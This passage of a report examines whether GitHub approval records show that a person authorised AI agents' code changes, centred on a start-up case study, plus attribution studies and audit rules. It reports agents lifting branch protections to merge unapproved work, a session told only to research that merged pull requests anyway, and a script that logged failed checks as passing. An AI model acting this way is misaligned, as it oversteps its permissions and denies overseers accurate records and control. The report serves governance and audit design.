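The design's biggest assumption is credential confinement, meaning that the agent can't reach the user's credentials. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with those credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass the adapter. The design also handles only one decider at each checkpoint, so it would have to be extended for a change that needs two approvals at once.

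*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar form of binding used in production at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Each approval is a receipt that works once, for a particular action, revision and environment, so a receipt for the test environment can't be used for production. In July 2026, a review of an already approved change led to a new revision, and the workflow discarded the old approval and test evidence. A replacement pull request then had passing checks, but they referred to an earlier state of the target branch, so the workflow stopped instead of accepting them.

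This is a single episode at one company, and the system's main designer carried out the audit. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that the revision can still change after the software checks it but before the software records the result.

### Approvals with conditions attached

On 16 October 2026, an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". Each needed a fix, tracked in a separate issue, for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

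Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, not in the text of an approval. On GitHub, a request for changes can block the merge, but if the reviewer isn't available, anyone with write permission can dismiss it, which may include the agent. A team that relies on these requests should restrict dismissal to named people.

MewDesign's software counts a reply as approval only if it matches a set phrase exactly. In one case, a reply contained the phrase and some additional text, so the software didn't count it. Work began only after an exact reply arrived two hours later. The rule can be annoying, but it means the software doesn't need to interpret qualified approvals such as "yes, but".

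Software can test some conditions. The payments lead could approve the migration provided that it holds no more than 450 refunds, and the deployment system could count them immediately before running it. That check would also catch the busy weekend. Software can't test a condition such as "once the support staff know about it", so the lead should delay her approval until they know.

### Standing permissions and reused decisions

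A standing permission covers actions that nobody has proposed yet, so it can't be tied to a specific revision and needs another kind of limit. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific workflows, limits permissions by location. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permissions. GitHub similarly lets administrators choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

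Under the guarded-commit design, a rule that approves changes automatically must state which cases it covers, what its checks test, which failures they would miss and how to undo the result. A rule for documentation, for example, could approve changes to listed files but never to login code or deployment scripts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions another option, in which a tool learns to approve web searches automatically if the user always approves them. If the tool did the same for shell commands, a user who approved them out of fatigue could teach it to stop asking. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't allow a record of agreement alone to authorise a rule.

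The guarded-commit design also allows an earlier decision to be reused if the policy is the same, the context is equivalent and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. The system then writes a new record for the current artefact, with a reference to the original decision. For pull requests, an equivalent context means the same repository, the same test and analysis results, and the same diff apart from details such as line endings.

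The replay shows how many reviews this would have saved, and how often the result would have differed from what a person had decided:

| Records | Number | Reviews avoided by reuse | Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | Avoided reviews with a different result (reuse and rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
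| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule in use) | About 38% |

One translation rule looked careful because it skipped review only for short, low-risk passages that passed checks on terminology and structure. Yet in about 63% of the additional reviews it avoided, the result differed from the human reviewer's decision. Some reviewers had smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, which the checks didn't test for. A different result isn't necessarily wrong, because the reviewer may have made the mistake.

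The matches for translations also left out the draft translation. They compared the source passage and the language pair, so a decision about one draft could be reused for a different one. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that reuse is safe only if the match includes everything relevant to the decision, or a check covers whatever the match omits.

Code can have the same problem. After the other team's switch from pence to pounds, a rebased refund change would have the same diff and, if the tests missed the fault, the same test results. The system could then reuse the old approval for code that lets a £500 refund through without a supervisor. Exact reuse avoided only 0.9% of pull request reviews in the replay, so asking the reviewer again would add little work for a payments team.

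## Can an approval record show that a person decided?

An approval can identify the exact revision that merged without showing who decided to accept it. GitHub records the account that approved, and separation of duties assumes that each account represents one person. That assumption failed at Bashi AI, where coding agents used the accounts of the people who directed them. Manji, the company's technical lead, compared twelve weeks of GitHub records with saved transcripts of agent sessions to see what the approvals could still show.

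### A start-up whose agents used people's accounts

Bashi AI builds software that reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for analysts at credit funds. Prospective clients asked how it protects those documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. SOC 2 doesn't require review by a second person, but Bashi AI chose to offer such review as its evidence of approval. Every change to the main branch and every release to production had to pass one required check and be approved from an account other than the author's.

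The engineering team had a technical lead and two engineers. The lead ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some built features, a coordinating session ran the merges, and a project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All of these sessions used the lead's GitHub login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch rules. The engineers' agents used the engineers' logins, and no agent had its own account.

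The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July 2026, when the company created the repository, and 16 October. Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carry an explicit marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author, and 428 came from the lead's account without one. The surviving transcripts, which begin on 14 September, show that agent sessions opened 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests from the lead's account that merged after that date. A program that updates software libraries opened another 63. The remaining 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a marker, and Manji doesn't count them as human-written because the engineers used agents too.

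To find out who had submitted approvals and merges, Manji searched about 2,240 session files for the commands that perform them and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed. A hand check of 30 matches found one error, in a merge.

### Seventy-one unknown deciders

Bashi AI tightened its rule in stages. The table leaves out the library updates:

| Period | Merges | Merges with the core gate property |
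|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did. From 3 October, all 263 merges into main had the core gate property, meaning that another account had approved the merged revision and the required check had passed on it, both before the merge. An auditor who stopped there would conclude that a second person had accepted every change. Manji went on to ask whose approval each merge depended on:

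| Account that approved | Pull request opened from | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's account | 7 |
| The lead's | An engineer's account, with agent markers | 57 |
| The lead's | An engineer's account, without markers | 14 |

In the last two rows, which cover 71 merges (27%), an agent session submitted the only valid approval from the lead's account. In 57 of these, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it, but GitHub's record looks like one colleague approving another's work.

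The company had designed its workflow so that sessions submitted approvals from the lead's account, so the sessions weren't breaking any rules. From 28 September, sessions submitted every approval that the account gave on engineers' pull requests, 86 pull requests in all. Most of the approval commands ran a script that approved a pull request only if every check on its latest revision had passed.

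Some of these approvals relayed the technical lead's decisions. For others, the lead left the decision to sessions instructed to review the change adversarially. GitHub's entries don't distinguish the two, and the lead didn't record which were which. Manji describes them as "71 approvals whose decider cannot be established".

The 71 approvals therefore don't show whether a person decided to accept the changes. A payments lead who studies the refund migration and tells her agent to approve it has made the decision, even though the agent submits the approval, so it would be wrong to report that the 71 changes reached main without a human decision. But if the company has to show that a person accepted each change, it can't do so for these merges, even if the technical lead considered some of them carefully.

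The transcripts don't settle whether a person decided, even though they include whatever a person typed to a session. Matching an approval to a command doesn't show who wanted the command to run. Sessions also sent each other messages, so an instruction to approve may not have come from a person. The transcripts include the project-management session's own review of the code, but they don't show whether the lead read the change.

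By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to test the changes in production and to read these approvals as the technical lead's own. Manji plans to disclose the practice in the company's description of its systems.

Transcripts were available only from the lead's machine, so nobody could check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals. The count of 71 agent-submitted approvals is therefore a minimum, and the other 192 merges can't serve as a comparison group of purely human approvals.

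### Merges that avoided the gate

Because the sessions used an administrator's login, they could also switch off the branch rules. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted the rule. That session and its helper agents merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule two hours later. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

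This happened again in the transition period, first on 29 September, when a script removed the approval requirement for ten seconds. Then, during a security repair that the team had recorded as an emergency, scripts repeatedly exempted administrators from the rules just before a merge and removed the exemption just afterwards.

Of the 59 merges in this period, 18 lacked the core gate property, and 17 of those broke the company's own rule. Thirteen of the 17 received approval after the merge, and the other four never did. Every unapproved merge into a protected branch matched a rule change in the transcripts, and agent sessions had made all the rule changes Manji found there. The transcripts would not show changes made through GitHub's website. A session may have had good authority to suspend the rule during an emergency. But the same login let it both approve a change and remove the approval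 requirement, so the rule did not limit what an agent could do.

The emergency also exposed a fault in the merge script. On 1 October, with enforcement off, only the script still verified that tests had passed. After a re-run of a failed job, it read the pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required check. It merged four pull requests, and the change log recorded all four as passing. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, so the changes may have been sound. But an auditor who relied on the change log would have believed that the tests had passed. The company has since corrected the script.

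On 14 October, after enforcement had stabilized, agents merged pull requests with stale approvals into branches that the rules didn't cover. They had built a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes and wrote a review of each. The coordinating session then merged the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds with a single command.

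Each merge gave the pull request below it a new head, so six of the seven merged on stale approvals. Tests on those six new heads started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all of them passed. The company's rule covered only main and production, so these merges broke no rule. The rule did cover the bottom pull request, which now contained the whole redesign (1,325 changed lines in 56 files), and GitHub dismissed its old approval. The engineer approved it again 34 minutes after the last of the seven merges, and the check passed before it entered main. GitHub's history shows all seven earlier merges as the technical lead's work.

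Instructions did not work as a control. On 19 August, a session that had been told to do research, report back and take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team found out from a routine query, not from the session's report. This account comes from an incident record written the same day, because the transcript had expired. Branch protection now blocks unapproved merges into main, but a session could still merge an *approved* pull request after being told not to.

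Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. Three had a mechanism that enforced them, and seven had a partial one. The other 35 were text that a session might never read. A model helped sort the corrections and nobody repeated the sorting, so the exact split is uncertain, but most were clearly instructions alone.

Manji argues that all of these weaknesses existed before coding agents did. People had long shared logins and written scripts that read the wrong status. The agents ran into the weaknesses more often, and GitHub recorded the agents' actions under a person's name.

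### What the engineers said they read

On 18 October, Manji asked the two engineers, called E1 and E2 in the study, to rate three statements from 1 to 5 and to describe how they review.

| Statement | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line of agent-built pull requests | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing them takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
| I know when an agent prepared a pull request opened from someone else's account | 2 | 3 |

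E1's review agents first read the diff, run the tests and draft a review. E1 then usually reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line". E1 also checks the agents' findings against real data and test runs, edits or accepts the exact text to post, and decides whether to block the change. E2 focuses on agent-written tests and needless complexity in the code.

On this account, a person did decide on E1's approvals, but the approvals don't mean that this person read all the code. Manji points out that someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

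Both engineers said that review helped when they compared a change with something outside the diff. E1 found that a test that had passed in the automated checks failed in three of five runs on E1's machine. The team fixed it before the merge. E2 gave the example of testing boundary values, and the refund team's misplaced 200 is a boundary fault.

The engineers thought review added little when they looked at the diff alone or approved an unchanged diff again. Such repeat approvals were common. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because a pull request's head had changed, and in 29 of those cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. On days when the engineers approved anything, each gave a median of 6.5 approvals. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests in this period, compared with 2.7% before. None of these numbers measures how closely anyone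 read the changes.

A record can also be wrong about a decision that a person did make. For example, E1 gave the two conditional approvals of 16 October, but the lead's account merged both changes with the condition unmet. E1 later opened a separate pull request for one of the missing fixes. These merges fell just after the study's cutoff, so they aren't among the 263, but an auditor applying the same test would find nothing wrong with the approvals.

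### How far the study can be trusted

The count of 71 comes from GitHub's records and from commands in the transcripts, not from anyone's memory. All 15 approval matches checked by hand were correct. The count also reflects badly on the company that published it, which makes an error in the company's favor less likely.

Other parts of the study are weaker. The author directed the agents, had administrator rights and chose which incidents to record. The author also managed both engineers, who had little anonymity and some reason not to criticise the process. Claude helped with the analysis and writing, although Manji checked the figures. Outsiders cannot see the transcripts because of client confidentiality. The history of the branch rules depends partly on the change log that recorded the four false passes, which agents helped to write.

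No auditor has examined the evidence, so we don't know whether one would accept the 71 approvals. Full enforcement lasted only two weeks at one company. The 27% figure largely reflects one lead's decision to send approvals through agents, so it isn't an estimate for other teams. Other teams should expect the same uncertainty wherever an agent can approve through a person's login.

### The same gap in public records

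Git commits can credit a person with work that a language model did. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language-model sessions wrote a computer-checkable proof and produced all 2,778 commits, but Git attributes 2,314 of these (83%) to human accounts. Only 324 of those 2,314 name an agent as co-author, so the other 1,990 look like ordinary human work.

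Researchers who look for agents by such markers will therefore miss some. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of how to detect agents' commits, advises treating the number found this way as a minimum, and a "human" label as meaning only that nobody recognised any sign of an agent. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 agent-made pull requests from the human-written group in their public data. They could find these only because an account name or the text of the pull request revealed the agent.

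This matters for the largest study of who merges agents' work. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools from public repositories, and recorded who started each one and whose account merged it. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while human accounts made almost all the merges.

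Accounts that the researchers classed as automated carried out only 54 merges, 0.24% of the total. In 33 of these, a person had already reviewed the change, so the automation may have been carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent may have decided to merge them, or a person may have set up automatic merging in advance, and the timelines look the same in both cases. Chung and Hassan conclude that the logs show who executed a merge but not who decided on it.

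They treat the 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided for themselves. That limit holds only if people, not agents, were using the accounts classified as human. Their method classifies an account by GitHub's account type and by words in its name, such as "bot" or "claude", so it would count an agent using an ordinary personal login as a person. At Bashi AI, the lead's account made 317 of the 332 merges from 28 September onwards, and agent sessions issued the merge command or ran the merge script for at least 262 of them. This method would probably have classified all 317 as human.

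The same problem may affect the finding about who starts the work. Chung and Hassan classify at least 95.6% of pull requests from Claude Code and OpenAI's tools as started by people. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding tools and found that they assign authorship differently. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the person as co-author. Claude Code adds the agent as a co-author, and users can turn this off. Part of the apparent difference between tools could therefore come from whom each tool names as author.

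Chung and Hassan's data are also old for this field, since more than nine in ten of the pull requests date from April to September 2025. Their study is good evidence that automated accounts rarely merged agents' work in public projects at that time, but much weaker evidence that people made the decisions. About three quarters of the pull requests from OpenAI's tools reached their outcome without a recorded review. If one of these was merged, the merge may be the only sign that anyone accepted the change.

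GitHub's audit log has a field for whether an agent performed an action, but GitHub presumably can't fill it in correctly when an agent uses a person's login. Farrag and Saber also found that the documented log entry for a submitted review includes neither the verdict nor anything about what the reviewer assessed. The verdict is available only from the pull request itself. Their study, which has not been peer reviewed, covers only published documents, so it can't show what GitHub records beyond its documentation.

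An approval under an agent's own name is easier to interpret. When an administrator allows Copilot's approvals to count, the record shows that Copilot gave them. The administrator has decided in advance to trust this kind of approval, so a particular change can be approved without anyone deciding on it. Farrag and Saber describe a similar arrangement in Cursor, which can approve pull requests below a risk level that the user sets once. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but the researchers found no record that would show whether the user had done so.

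Even when a person presses the button, the approval shows only that they pressed it. The same is true of the click that lets workflows run on a pull request from GitHub's agent. GitHub advises people to read the code first, but the click works whether or not they do.

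## How should a team record who authorised a change?

Nobody can reconstruct who decided on the 71 merges at Bashi AI, because the company didn't record those decisions at the time. To know later who authorised a change, a team has to record that person's decision when they make it. Git and GitHub already keep several markers that could help, but most record a name or an account, which an agent may be using.

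### What the usual markers prove

| Marker | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer fields | The names set on the machine that made the commit | Whether that person or an agent wrote the code |
| Co-author or "assisted-by" line | Someone, or some tool, declared that an agent helped | How much the agent did, and whether unmarked commits also had help |
| Sign-off line | A declaration of responsibility in a person's name | Whether that person added it |
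| Cryptographic signature | Someone or something with access to a key signed this exact commit | Who used the key, and whether anyone accepted the change |
| Review record | An account gave a verdict on a revision at a certain time | Who was using the account, and what they had read |
| Link to a session log | Where to find the agent's instructions and commands | Whether the link is correct, and who decided |

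Each Git commit names an author, who is supposed to be whoever wrote the change, and a committer, who is supposed to be whoever created the commit. The two can differ after a colleague rebases the branch. Git copies both names from settings on the machine without checking them, so an agent on the refund engineer's laptop will normally commit under her name, and neither name shows whether an agent was involved.

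Co-author and "assisted-by" lines are *trailers*, lines of text at the end of a commit message. At Bashi AI, Manji found that whether a change had them depended more on the workflow than on who wrote the code. Trailers can be detailed. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) wrote on the Linux kernel's mailing list that it was "pretty easy to teach the agent" to note whether it had helped with design, code or tests. Such a note may help a reviewer, but it is still the agent's own account of its work.

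A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge. The signing software computes it from the commit and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the files and message haven't changed since. But if the engineer's key is unlocked on her laptop, the agent's commits will carry valid signatures from that key, just as hers do.

A link to the session log can lead a reader to the instructions behind a change, if the team saves the transcript before the harness deletes it. Manji recommends putting the session's identifier in every review and merge message. The identifier is only the agent's claim unless something ties it to the agent's own account. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, leaves a better trace. When a comment on a pull request starts a new Copilot session, GitHub adds a "Copilot has started work" event to the timeline, so the record doesn't depend on the agent reporting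 it.

### The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line because "only humans can legally certify" the statement. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that has fixed a bug must leave the result for that person to review and never send anything itself.

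This document shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). It originally also asked for an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened those details to "LLM", arguing that the names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. On 8 October 2026, the project's Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 developers, agreed to drop the trailer. A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal, but the current text of the rule no longer mentions the trailer.

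The main reason was that few people used the trailer. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle (about 10%) carried it. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. A share of changes and a share of people aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many contributors didn't disclose their use. The project also couldn't enforce the rule. One developer wrote in a mailing-list reply that people can deny having used AI, and there is "no definite proof".

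A sign-off is also text that an agent could type, but it works better than the "Assisted-by" trailer because maintainers can see when it is missing and won't take the patch. A patch without the trailer looks exactly like one that a person wrote unaided. The sign-off also gives maintainers a named person to question. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued that contributors' understanding of their code matters, not which tools they used.

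A company can borrow the idea of a declaration that only people may make, but the kernel's declaration wouldn't be enough for the refund limit. The engineer's sign-off would show, at most, that she takes responsibility for submitting the code, not that the payments lead wants the limit. The kernel also relies on contributors to follow the rule, so a company that needs stronger evidence has to stop agents from making the declaration.

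### Reserving approvals for people

Manji proposes several changes to GitHub accounts and branch rules. Each closes a different gap, and each leaves another open:

| Remedy | Gap it closes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own account | An agent's actions look like a person's | One agent approves another agent's change |
| Let only people hold the credentials for their accounts | An agent approves in a person's name | An agent's approval from its own account still counts |
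| Require approval from a code owner, and list only people as owners | An agent's approval satisfies the rule | The person who directed the agent approves its work |
| Require someone other than the pusher to approve the latest push | A reviewer adds code to a pull request and then approves it herself | She has her agent push the code from its own account |
| Let only people change the branch rules | An agent suspends the rule that limits it | A person suspends it, or tells a colleague to |

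Separate accounts are a first step, but they don't ensure that a person approved the change. Suppose one agent opens the refund pull request and a second agent approves it, each from its own account. This satisfies a rule that requires one approval from a non-author, although no person has looked at the code. On GitHub, the team can't remove the second agent's ability to review without also removing its ability to open pull requests, because the same permission covers both. The rule therefore has to exclude agents' approvals from its count. The draft source-code standard of SLSA, a framework for supply-chain security, requires agreement between two trusted persons, which two accounts don't guarantee.

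A *code-owners file* can exclude agents from giving the required approval. It lists who owns each part of the code, and the branch rules can require an owner's approval for any change to that part. If all the owners are people, agents can still comment and submit reviews, but their approvals won't satisfy the rule. The code-owners file has to cover every path that matters, since a change to a file without an owner doesn't need an owner's approval. It should also name human owners for itself, or an agent could add its own account to the list in a change that another agent approves.

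GitHub has since added a more specific rule that supplements the code-owners file. A team can require, for example, a review from the data platform team for every SQL file, or two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication (GitHub, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). The payments company could use the rule to require someone from the payments team to approve every migration, as long as nobody adds an agent's account to that team.

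Giving the agent a separate account can let an engineer approve work she directed. When the agent uses her login, GitHub treats her as the author and won't let her approve the pull request. When the agent opens it from its own account, her approval can count as a second person's, even though she wrote the brief and directed the work. The last-push rule doesn't prevent this if the agent also made the last push. The team needs to record who directed each session and have someone else approve the result.

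The agent must also have no access to the engineer's login, so it shouldn't run on her laptop, where the command-line tool or browser may be signed in as her. It can keep permission to push code and merge approved changes, so the reserved credentials don't slow the rest of its work.

These remedies follow from how GitHub works, but Manji hasn't tested them. Three days after the study ended, agents at Bashi AI were still using the lead's account and the last-push rule was still off. Manji plans to give the agents their own identity before the audit, and cites another project that moved its agent to a separate account in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Manji also doesn't know whether the last-push rule would have rejected some of the agents' approvals at Bashi AI. In those cases, the approving account had also made the last push, but only to bring the branch up to date, and GitHub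 may not count that as a push that needs review.

The extra work for people depends on how many approvals agents have been giving. At Bashi AI, a person would have had to give about five more approvals a day during the two weeks of full enforcement. Reviewing each of those carefully would be a lot of work, so a team could be tempted to satisfy the new rules by approving each change with one click instead.

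### GitHub's rules for Copilot

When Copilot writes a pull request, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked for it. Without this rule, that person could direct the agent and then approve its work as the second reviewer, because the agent has a separate account. GitHub describes the rule only for Copilot, so it may not cover another company's agent.

The option to count Copilot's own approval towards merge requirements has been in public preview since 1 September 2026. An enterprise can keep it off everywhere or let its organisations decide, and an organisation can leave the choice to individual repositories. Every Copilot review now also includes an "approval assessment" of whether the pull request is ready. GitHub says that this assessment alone never counts towards the merge requirements.

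So a reader who finds something like "approved" on a Copilot pull request has to work out which of these it is:

| What appears on the pull request | Does it count? | What it shows about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's assessment that the change is ready | No | Copilot gave its opinion |
| Copilot's approval | Only if an administrator has allowed it for those files | An administrator accepted this kind of change in advance |
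| Approval from the person who asked for the change | No | The requester's account accepted the result |
| Approval from another reviewer's account | Yes, if that account has the necessary permission | A second person decided, unless an agent can use the account |

GitHub doesn't say in its announcement whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot wrote the pull request, so a team should try this in a test repository before turning the feature on. Also requiring a human code owner's approval would keep a person involved either way.

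A reader also needs to know which settings applied when a change was merged. GitHub shows the current branch rules, but Manji points out that it doesn't show past ones in the same place. If an administrator lets Copilot approve changes to the refund code for only a week, someone who looks later will find a merge that seems to have broken the rules. The team should record each change to these settings, with the administrator's name, the time, the affected files and the reason. This entry is the closest thing to a person's authorisation for a change that only Copilot approved.

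### A minimal authorisation record

The payments lead's decision on the release doesn't fit into a GitHub approval, because it also covers the production setting. The team can record her decision in eight fields. Here they are for the refund limit, with an invented name and invented details:

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | Helen Marsh, payments lead | The company's sign-in system |
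| Authority | Owner of refund policy, under version 4 of the company's approval list | The approval list |
| Artefact hash | One hash covering the migration and everything it loads, the production setting and the version of the service | The deployment system |
| Evidence shown | A rehearsal on last night's data, in which 412 refunds went on hold and the reverse script released them all; the limit, displayed as £200 | The deployment system, which keeps a copy |
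| Decision and conditions | Approved for one release to production, if the migration will hold no more than 450 refunds | Marsh |
| Time | 10 November 2026, 15:00 UTC | The confirmation service |
| Channel | The release form, through Marsh's own login and security key | The confirmation service |
| Executing session | Deployment run 2291, requested by agent session 7f3c; 415 refunds went on hold | The deployment system, after the run |

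The authority field is separate from the decider field because someone, such as the code reviewer, could make a real decision without having the authority to. Including the version of the approval list lets a reader check who had that authority in November, even if Marsh has since changed jobs.

Keeping the evidence helps the team find out what went wrong. Suppose refunds above £2 start going to supervisors. If the form displayed "£2", Marsh overlooked the mistake. If it displayed "£200", the form showed her a different number from the one in production, and asking her to be more careful won't help.

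The last field can only be completed after the run, so it should be a new entry that refers to the decision without changing it. The entry should include both the agent's session, which requested the release, and the deployment run, which carried it out. The team should also keep refusals, because a refusal followed by a deployment of the same hash would reveal a broken gate, which approvals alone could not show.

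Few changes need all eight fields in a separate form. For an ordinary merge, GitHub already records the account, the verdict, the revision and the time. If only people can use code owners' accounts, the code-owners file shows who had the authority to approve, and the team mainly has to add what the reviewer relied on and which session merged the change. The full form is worth the effort for decisions like the release, where a mistake would affect customers and the person with authority doesn't work in GitHub.

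### Why the agent shouldn't write the record

A record is evidence of Marsh's decision only if it would probably look different had she not made it. The agent could easily fill in the form, since it already has the hash, the rehearsal result and Marsh's chat messages. But it could then write "Marsh approved at 15:00" whether she approved, gave an ambiguous answer or never saw the request. The entry can be wrong even if the agent isn't dishonest. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the orchestrator took an ambiguous reply as consent and treated the extra work as approved.

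According to Manji, a record of the decision is useful as evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use, such as an approval from an account that no agent holds. Protecting the record afterwards doesn't make it reliable, because a ledger that accepts no edits also preserves false entries, and a signature adds little if the agent can use the key.

For the refund release, such a channel could work like this:

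1. The agent asks the deployment system to release a particular revision.
2. The deployment system computes the hash, collects the rehearsal result and the production setting, and passes them to a separate confirmation service.
3. The service shows them to Marsh on a device the agent can't access. She signs in with her security key and approves or refuses.
4. The service writes the record and sends her answer to the deployment system. The agent learns the result but can't change it.

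An entry for Marsh now exists only if someone used her login and her key. She may still have approved without reading, or lent her key to a colleague, so the record doesn't prove that she thought about the decision. But the entry can't have come from an agent that misread a message or approved the change on its own assessment. She can still write "go ahead with the release" in the chat, which the agent can treat as an instruction to send the request, and she then confirms it herself.

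The agent also shouldn't control what Marsh sees. If it wrote the summary on the form, it might describe the migration as "adds a field for the supervisor's name" and leave out the held refunds. Her approval would be genuine, but she would have misunderstood the change. The facts on the form should come from the script and the rehearsal, and the agent can add an explanation labelled as its own.

A team can easily give an agent a way to approve changes as Marsh by accident. An agent that controls a browser might find Marsh signed in. An agent that handles her email might read a login code, and one that posts through her chat account could answer an approval request sent there. The team can check for this by sending a harmless test request and telling the agent to get it approved by any route it can find. If an approval appears without Marsh touching her key, the record can't show that she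 decided.

### What an approval should assert

A reader may be sure that a person approved a change but not know what that person meant by approving it. The Bashi AI engineer whose agents draft the reviews says the effort is moving "away from reading code and more towards decisions". Manji concludes that this engineer, by approving a change, asserts that a person validated the agents' findings and accepted the change.

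The Linux kernel project's rule makes the submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the project also runs several AI models to review each patch. The submitter must still review the code.

A team can choose either standard, and can use a stricter one for riskier code, but it should write down which one an approval stands for. For the refund code, the reviewer's approval could mean, "I tested refunds of £200 and £200.01 myself, checked each of the review agent's findings, and accept this code for the main branch. I did not read every line." The payments lead's approval could mean, "The limit should be £200, it should cover pending refunds, and I accept that some customers will wait." Writing this out lets the team see that nobody claims to have read all of the code, and decide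 whether that is acceptable for software that pays out money.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the review agent misses a fault and the reviewer, who checked everything the agent found, misses it too. Under the kernel's policy, the person who submits the code is fully responsible. This rule is clear, gives that person a strong reason to look beyond the agent's findings, and is fair to a contributor who can wait to send a patch until they understand it. But an employee who has to approve thirty agent-written changes a day has less choice. If she alone is responsible, the company can save money on review while she takes the blame for missed faults.

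It would be fairer to divide responsibility by who decided what. The reviewer is responsible for the checks she said she made and for accepting the change on that basis. Whoever decided that an agent could read changes in place of a person is responsible for that choice, and should find out what kinds of fault the agent misses. The payments lead is responsible for the policy. None of them can pass their share to the agent, because it can't be held to account.

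For this division to work, the team has to keep the agent's draft review under the agent's account, separate from the version the reviewer posts. If the only record is a single text under her name, nobody can tell later whether the agent missed the fault or warned her about it and she deleted the warning.

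## How does an auditor find a checkpoint and test that it held?

An auditor who reviews a change to the refund limit months later has to work out from the records where the change should have waited for a person and whether it did. She also needs to know what the company has promised, because she tests the change against that.

### What the auditor tests

In a SOC 2 audit, the company largely decides what it promises. Auditors evaluate and report on its controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), according to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023). The change-management criterion, CC8.1, covers a change from authorisation to implementation but, as Manji points out, doesn't require review by a second person.

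In 2022, AICPA revised its *points of focus*, which give context for meeting each criterion. Accounting firms describe them differently. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* calls them new control requirements and stresses that no one should approve or test their own work. AAFCPAs (2023) explains that the criteria haven't changed since 2017 and that the points of focus are only considerations that could apply. AAFCPAs' reading fits better with Manji's.

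The company therefore writes its own control, and the wording determines what the auditor can test. Under "A non-author approves every change," an agent's approval counts if the agent uses an account other than the author's. If the control requires approval by "a person other than the author," the company needs evidence that a person decided.

An auditor can ask whether a control would work as designed and whether it worked throughout a period. An appendix published by the Department of Labor (2022) notes that the SOC 2 criteria are used to evaluate both. A Type 1 report covers the design at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period. A screenshot of the branch rules on 31 December is evidence of the design, but it would look the same if a script had switched the approval rule off for ten seconds in November, as happened at Bashi AI in September.

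SLSA's *Source*, the supply-chain standard for source code, is more specific. Its four levels add, in turn, version control, a preserved history with evidence of how each revision came about, rules that the platform enforces continuously, and review by two people. At the top level, two *trusted persons*, which the standard defines as humans authorised by the organisation, must agree to the final revision of a change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

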